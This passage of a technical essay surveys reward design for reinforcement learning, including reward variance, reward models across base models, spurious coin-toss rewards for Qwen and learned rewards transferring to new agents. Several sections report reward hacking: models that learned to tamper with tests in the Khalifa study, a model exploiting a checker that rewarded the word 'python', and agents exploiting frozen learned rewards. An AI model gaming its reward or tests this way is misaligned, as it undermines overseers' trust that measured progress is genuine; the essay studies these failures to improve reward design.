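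Guaranteeing validity can therefore reduce performance within a fixed budget. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) found that methods with such a guarantee often did worse than training on the designer's extra rewards. It proposes training on the task reward and the extra rewards together, while requiring the policy to do at least as well on the task as a comparison policy trained on the extra rewards alone. This minimum rises as the comparison policy improves, but if a stronger learner starts exploiting the extra rewards, the comparison policy gets worse at the task and the minimum falls.

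## Whether one reward suits different language models

For a language model, the learner includes the model that training starts from, so two teams can use the same reward, algorithm and settings and get different results because one started from Alibaba's Qwen and the other from Meta's Llama. The reward usually comes from a reward model or an automatic checker.

A reward model learns from preferences between pairs of answers. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual method takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

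exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. The language model then trains to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

An automatic checker is a program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so one might expect a checker to work equally well with every model.

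### Groups with nothing to compare

Many teams train against checkers with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its A is 2.65 and each wrong answer's A is −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all are right, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened to the model whose attempted bug repairs all scored zero.

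If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |

The same checker and problems can therefore give one model plenty to learn from and a much weaker or stronger model almost nothing. A designer can correct this without changing the reward, by choosing problems of suitable difficulty or sampling more answers. With 64 answers per group, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces both correct and incorrect answers in 47% of groups.

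Two models with the same initial success rate can still learn very different amounts from the same reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its original training. Two of these versions each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After further training with the same rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

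### Reward variance

A reward model rarely gives identical scores, but its scores can be so close together that the effect is much the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* with reward variance, the variance of the rewards for answers that the current policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. For a checker that gives 0 or 1, it is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%.

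Their first theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The theorem covers both the reward used in training and the true reward that the designer cares about. When the variance is low, the gradient that tells the policy which way to move is close to zero. Razin and colleagues also proved that it cannot grow quickly as training proceeds, because its rates of change are small too.

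Benchmarks usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order is perfectly accurate, but the variance of its scores is tiny. By the second theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, as long as it gives a much higher score to one good answer that the starting model already writes often enough.

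A third theorem concerns different starting models. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, X and Y, and one reward model scores only X highly while a second scores only Y highly. A starting model that writes X 20% of the time and Y once in 10,000 attempts has a reward variance of 0.16 under the first reward model and 0.0001 under the second, so it learns quickly from the first and extremely slowly from the second. For a starting model with the opposite probabilities, the order reverses. This reversal, which overfitting requires, can occur even if the two starting models are equally good on average.

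The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the second and third theorems also assume a policy with a separate parameter for each complete answer. The proofs show that such reversals exist, but not how often they occur with real reward models.

### Accurate reward models that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against seven rewards. They used ArmoRM, a large reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of answer pairs that came from Pythia itself rather than an existing dataset. The sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself. They put all seven on a common scale before comparing them.

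| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Half own answers, half dataset | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but this advantage was temporary. With longer training against an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as in the overoptimization curve. A designer who can train for only two epochs might therefore choose a different reward for the same model than one who can train for twenty.

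After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The second figure is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because two of the seven rewards were perfectly accurate and had the lowest variance, one of them by design. Among the five trained reward models, accuracy on the model's own answers and variance rose together. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

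The algorithm also matters. These runs used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would spread out scores that are close together, so it should reduce the harm from a reward whose scores are too close. It can't help when nearly all of a model's answers get exactly the same score.

Razin and colleagues then used each of four public reward models to train several starting models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model gave the largest gain in true reward depended on the starting model. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either. Each combination had only three runs, so some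 of the narrower wins may be luck, but the experiment directly tested whether one reward model is best for every language model.

### Reward models from a different base model

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score instead of text, so it has a starting model of its own. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this starting model has to match the policy's. They used PPO to train one policy starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests of ability.

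The starting model scored 54.1. Reward models that shared its origins and training prompts raised the score to about 60, as long as they were reasonably accurate. Above that level, accuracy made little difference, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model, such as Llama Instruct, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the base model had the larger effect. Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy, and a different penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't eliminate the difference.

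The mismatched models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were closely related. Both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues also limited the PPO test to reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded more distant model families.

Reward models gave different results when used to pick the best of 16 answers from the same Tulu model. Over 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, and reward models from other families did well. Picking the best answer requires only a correct ranking, so Razin and colleagues could prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this task. PPO also depends on the distance between scores, and it moves the policy towards new kinds of answer, on which a reward model may make new mistakes.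 A reward model can therefore be suitable for choosing among a language model's answers but not for training that model.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and build their own version from the policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished one. This is sensible, but the evidence covers only one policy. They didn't run the reverse test, which would use the Llama-based reward models to train a Llama Instruct policy. The reward models that failed with Tulu may have suited Llama, or they may have been poor rewards for PPO with any policy.

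### Checkers that make mistakes

Automatic checkers are more often right than reward models, but they reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. If these errors are random, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

In theory, reward errors only slow a model's learning as long as J is above zero. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which this held for one model but not for another. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

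What a model writes before training also affects which errors in the reward it can exploit. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Across a range of such faults, the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model used it before training. The same checker would therefore do little harm to a model that never writes "python".

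Small differences in earlier training can change whether a reward suits a model. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which included cheating by tampering with the tests. In later reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

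### Gains from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and several different rewards, including one that carried no information. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
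| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. With Llama and OLMo models, however, random rewards brought little improvement or made performance worse, although rewarding correct answers still helped OLMo.

A reward decided by coin toss is as likely to go to a wrong answer as to a right one, so on average it should not make any answer more or less likely. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gain, and as of late 2026 they still disagree.

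### Clipping and habits

The first explanation is a side effect of GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of answers and clips them, so once the probability of a token (a piece of text) has moved by more than about 20%, it stops reinforcing that change but still allows changes back towards the old value. With random rewards, a probability that has moved past this limit in either direction therefore tends to move back.

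These two effects don't balance for a token the model already favours. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. The upper limit is a 20% rise, which would take the probability to an impossible 1.02, so only the upward correction applies. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

One such habit is useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. According to Shao and colleagues, 61% of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without. Training with rewards decided by coin toss raised the share with code to as much as 96%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the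 same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 22 points.

Code clearly explains part of Qwen's gain, but the role of clipping is less certain. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, coin-toss rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though results varied widely between seeds and some runs did improve. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

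In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with the same model. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because a small push in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps while larger random pushes partly cancel. Results also vary too much between seeds for either team's runs to settle the question.

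### Remembered answers

The second explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any problem from LiveMathBench, a newer set. If this explanation is right, training with any reward that strengthens existing habits helps Qwen recall answers it has memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

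Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. On these problems, rewards for accuracy steadily improved performance, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data cutoff. Rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

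Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, which was not part of the models' original training. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to what it could already do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a standard prompt with a few worked examples.

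### Model strength

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't. In their experiments, a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on rewards assigned by coin toss, before training became unstable. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, also improved. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, although it may also have seen the test questions before.

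These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen-Math. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the models remembered the answers, because both the Llama base and the model it learned from show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note.

Their theory is also incomplete, because it explains why strong models suffer less from random rewards but not why they improve. They measure the damage from a random reward as the credit that correct answers should have received but didn't. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the average damage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so training a strong model is less erratic. But the damage is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. A perfect checker would have given the correct answers exactly n(G − n)/G in credit, so with a random reward they receive no net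 credit on average.

### The same answers and the same coin tosses

In the newest of these studies, Mao and colleagues removed one possible cause, differences in the training answers and their rewards. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun a second stage with more high-quality and task-focused data. They collected answers from each version, assigned random rewards once, and trained both versions on the same rewarded answers. They ran each combination 16 times.

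| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Both versions learned from identical data, so the number of correct answers that happened to get a reward cannot explain why the later version gained more. Something in the starting model caused the difference. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't fully explain the difference.

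The effect was unreliable. In a separate set of ordinary GRPO runs, the later version gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, but only because four of its eight runs reached 59% or more. Mao and colleagues tested twelve versions from the second stage of training, and the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. The gain exceeded 10 points for only three versions.

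In another experiment, they replaced every question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in some runs with random rewards. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random text, which suggests that in the successful runs it learned to make better use of something it could already do, such as working step by step and finishing with a readable answer.

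The three explanations can all be partly right. Clipping could explain how an update without information has a direction, and such an update could strengthen remembered answers and useful habits. Different models may also improve for different reasons.

### A fitted reward or an easy learner

The coin-toss result mostly shows that Qwen improves under almost any reward. Nobody tuned the coin toss to Qwen, and the correct reward works better than the coin toss with both Qwen and OLMo, so switching between these models doesn't change the ranking. By the definition of overfitting, the coin toss could be overfit to Qwen only when compared with a very weak reward, such as a constant one that leaves every model unchanged.

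Other results from Shao and colleagues do show a reward that suits one model but not another. They compared a reward for any boxed answer with one that also required the answer to contain no Python.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OLMo2-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer | improved | got worse |
| Boxed answer without Python | did not improve | gained 8.9 points |

Discouraging Python helped OLMo2-7B-SFT but was a mistake for Qwen, so the better reward for one model is the worse one for the other, as with the two humanoid-walking rewards for PPO and FastTD3. It helped OLMo because the model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its few answers without code. A designer who worked with only one of the models would have missed this difference.

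This kind of fitting matters less with a correct checker, because the model is rewarded for a right answer however it reaches it. It matters more for rewards based on a substitute for correctness, such as a particular format, the model's own majority answer or a reward model's score. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods for training with little or no correct supervision. Both worked well on Qwen models but rarely helped the other models.

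A designer who tests a new reward only on Qwen can credit the reward for gains that occur because the model is easy to improve. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The survey recommends testing more than one model family and including a random reward for comparison. Training with the correct reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with a random reward.

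## Whether a learned reward can train a new learner from scratch

Designers can also train a reward model alongside the policy, collecting new preferences as the policy's behaviour changes. People then correct the reward only on behaviour that this policy happens to show. A new policy trained from scratch will behave differently, so the reward may not work for it even if the first policy ended up behaving well.

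### One round of the loop

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained rewards this way for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They repeated four steps 50 times:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program stores clips of 50 steps each.
2. A labeller picks the better clip in each of about 40 random pairs.
3. The reward network trains on the preferences collected so far.
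4. SAC trains the policy on the updated reward.

The third step uses the same formula as reward models for language models, but with each clip's total reward in place of each answer's score.

In the corridor, suppose the policy has tried both the exit and the direct walk to the goal, and the labeller prefers the walk. The reward function that also rewards cells A and B gives the exit a total of 1 and the walk a total of 15, so it fits the preference almost perfectly. If the policy keeps walking straight to the goal, every later clip looks the same and the rewards for A and B remain. If it starts shuttling, the labeller sees this and marks it down, which corrects the reward function. Either way, the reward function works for this policy. A far-sighted policy trained later on the frozen reward function will shuttle, with no labeller to correct the reward.

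### Early signs in Atari games

One experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) collected all the preferences at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the rallies became extremely long. The reward had captured only part of the task, because the early clips did not cover what the agent did later.

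Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the learned reward from their most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Learning curves for three games, one run each, show the new agent earning more of the frozen reward as its real score collapsed, which suggests that the reward was faulty rather than that the agent was slow to learn.

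Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward was frozen. When labelling continued, the labeller soon saw clips of any new exploit. The researchers therefore favour having a person label clips throughout training, which in practice means fitting the reward again for each new learner.

### Freezing the reward and starting again

McKinney and colleagues studied these failures more systematically. In HalfCheetah, they varied how long SAC trained the policy between rounds of labelling, with total budgets of up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each budget, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new SAC agents on each. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, which also served as the task metric.

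Larger budgets produced better original policies but worse new ones. The new ones were probably worse because a policy that trains more between rounds soon produces almost only good clips. The clips ranged from bad to good with a budget of 1 million steps, but were concentrated near the top of that range with 8 million. A reward fitted to the 8-million-step clips may distinguish a good run from a slightly better one but give little guidance to an agent that can't run yet. The original policy had also learned from 50 successive rewards, each fitted to its behavior at the time, whereas the new agents got only the last one.

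The old and new agents used the same algorithm and settings, so a learned reward can fail with a learner that differs from the original only in its starting policy and seed. This is close to overfitting as defined earlier, since the large-budget rewards did better with the policies they were learned alongside and worse with others. The match isn't exact because each reward had its own original policy, and no one tested a reward with another reward's original policy.

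Someone who needs only one working policy can keep the one trained alongside the reward and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that a method whose reward can't train a new learner should be described as learning a policy, not a reward.

The effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one rewarded corner. Larger budgets did no significant harm there, and new policies did slightly better than the originals. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow after 400,000 steps, but the policies did not get worse.

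### Averaging several reward networks

Another test used a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a small gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training new agents, so any failure had to come from the reward.

With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Using five networks made hardly any difference to the original policies, so a designer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to use more than one. The paper gives no overall failure rate for either experiment.

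The original policies mostly stayed inside, so there were few clips of the outer half, and the networks' outputs there were largely arbitrary. Sometimes a network gave a rarely visited cell a higher reward than any cell inside, and the new policy went there. Each of the five networks trained on a different random resample of the preferences, so they tended to make different errors in rarely visited cells. If five errors are independent and equally large, their average is typically 1/√5, or 45%, of the size of one. Real networks share most of their data, so the reduction is smaller. Averaging lowers false peaks but adds no information about the outer half.

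A reward learned from narrow data can still train a new agent from scratch. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted a reward network to an expert's moves in a grid where the goal appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal, but the network learned to output 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was. This fits the data because an agent standing on the goal hides it. PPO agents trained from scratch on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a version with goals in both corners. In that version, the network output about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so the reward was still highest in the right cells. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed the goals. As with Metoyer's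 reset action, the fault doesn't show until the environment changes.

### Repeated rounds with language models

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) attributes severe overoptimization in language models to the same lack of coverage. A reward model trained on a limited set of answers from one policy is unlikely to give accurate estimates for every answer another policy might produce. The earlier results on iterated training showed that retraining the reward model on each new policy's answers reduces the problem.

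Those results show that the reward can keep up with a changing policy. To repeat McKinney's test, a developer would freeze the reward model from the last round and train the original starting model on it in a single run. I expect milder failures than in HalfCheetah, because the starting language model already writes fluent answers, while a new HalfCheetah agent moves at random. But the comparisons in later rounds could still be mostly between good answers, which would leave the reward model less reliable at scoring the starting model's mistakes.

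### Recovering a reward from adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, the learned reward can become constant, which leaves a new policy nothing to learn from. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every action, so every action gets the same reward.

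Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, AIRL, that leaves a usable reward behind. They gave the discriminator this form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and the network learns only f.

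Suppose the expert goes right 90% of the time in some state. Training ends when the policy does the same.

| Action | f | Reward for the finished policy | Reward for a new policy at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.11 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Left | −2.30 | 0 | −1.61 |

The finished policy gets the same reward for both actions, as in GAIL. But f is still higher for going right, because the formula accounts separately for how likely the policy is to take each action. A new policy can therefore learn from f.

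This f only records which actions the expert preferred, and those actions may be wrong in another environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms absorb any potential-based shaping, and g, which depends only on the state, is kept as the reward. Behaviour alone can't identify a reward, but restricting g to states removes much of the ambiguity. g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are suitably connected.

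They tested this by shrinking and disabling the two front legs of a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to run. A new policy trained on g learned to crawl on the hind legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy that GAIL had copied from the expert. However, restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowered AIRL's score in the unmodified HalfCheetah task from 1,840 to 892, probably because the true reward there includes a penalty for large actions. All the robot experiments used one algorithm, TRPO (a predecessor of PPO), so they show transfer to a changed environment but not to a different algorithm.

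### Recovering the reward with PPO or SAC

In principle, AIRL works with any algorithm that improves a policy. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared AIRL using PPO with AIRL using SAC. SAC was better at copying the expert, learning faster than PPO on four simulated robots and coming close to the expert's scores. But in altered mazes and with altered ants, the rewards learned with SAC trained new agents worse than those learned with PPO, the pattern already described for inferred rewards. The setup with the better original policy also produced the worse reward in HalfCheetah.

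Each result used five seeds. Zhang and colleagues also tried the PPO rewards from six points late in training, and all six worked, so a lucky stopping point doesn't explain the success.

They blame the bonus that SAC gives for randomness. According to their proof, the recovered reward contains an extra term, the average of γα log π(a′|s′) over the next state and action, where α sets the size of the bonus. This term depends on how the policy behaved in the original environment, so it can mislead a policy in a new one. I find this only partly convincing, because AIRL's reward already subtracts log π and so gives PPO a similar bonus.

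*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by an overlapping team, attributes the same pattern to unstable training. In its calculation, updates vary more when an off-policy learner corrects for its older data by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's. Standard SAC doesn't use that weight, so the calculation doesn't describe it directly.

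TD3 could help separate the two explanations, since it is off-policy but has no bonus for randomness. Zhang and colleagues tried it inside AIRL, but its gradients vanished and it failed at the imitation stage.

Training with SAC can still produce a good reward. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, trained policies with SAC but replaced adversarial training with small, controlled changes to the reward. Their method closely recovered the true reward in a 7 × 7 grid. In LunarLander, a reward learned in still air mostly worked after they added wind, though some landings failed. They did not run the method with PPO, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the problem comes from combining SAC with adversarial training.

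### Learning one reward over many lifetimes

The strongest favourable evidence comes from *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, whose learned reward also helped Q-learning agents. Its training procedure differs from the preference loop in an important way:

1. Draw a new task and a new random policy.
2. Train the policy for several updates on the learned reward.
3. Calculate how a small change in the reward function would have altered those updates, and through them the task return over the rest of the policy's lifetime. Change the reward function to raise that return.
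4. Repeat the second and third steps until the lifetime ends, then discard the policy and keep the reward function.

In McKinney's loop, the reward is used on an untrained policy only once, at the start. Here every lifetime starts with an untrained policy, so a reward that gave such policies no guidance would score badly during its own training. BARFI also adjusts a reward by calculating how the reward affects the policy's updates, but it continues from the same settled policy each time.

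The reward function is a network with a memory of the agent's whole lifetime, so the rewards it gives can change as the agent learns. In one gridworld, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, and these values changed with each lifetime. The learned reward steered agents towards A and C in the first few episodes, then towards whichever of the two had turned out to be worth more. It steered them away from B throughout.

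To test transfer in this gridworld, the researchers trained agents with reversed controls and agents that could also move diagonally, in addition to the Q-learning agents. The reward helped both new kinds of agent because it depended on changes in the agent's situation, not on the actions themselves. RL², a method that transfers a trained policy instead of a reward, learned faster with the original controls but did poorly when they were reversed.

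All the agents used in training were actor-critic learners, so the procedure never selected for a reward that works with Q-learning. The transfer to Q-learning was a by-product, and the researchers showed it in only one small world. Training did vary the starting policies and the tasks, and McKinney's results suggest that varying the starting policy matters a great deal. A designer using the preference loop could introduce similar variation by occasionally restarting the policy and labelling its behaviour while it is still bad at the task.

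Tuning over many learners would extend the same idea to algorithms and settings. The average in the tuning-loop formula would then cover learners drawn from the wider set D as well as random variation.

The gradient method requires every algorithm in D to allow the calculation in the third step. Trial and error doesn't, but testing each candidate reward with four algorithms takes four times as many training runs as testing it with one. The selected reward may also do worse with any one of the algorithms than a reward tuned for that algorithm alone.
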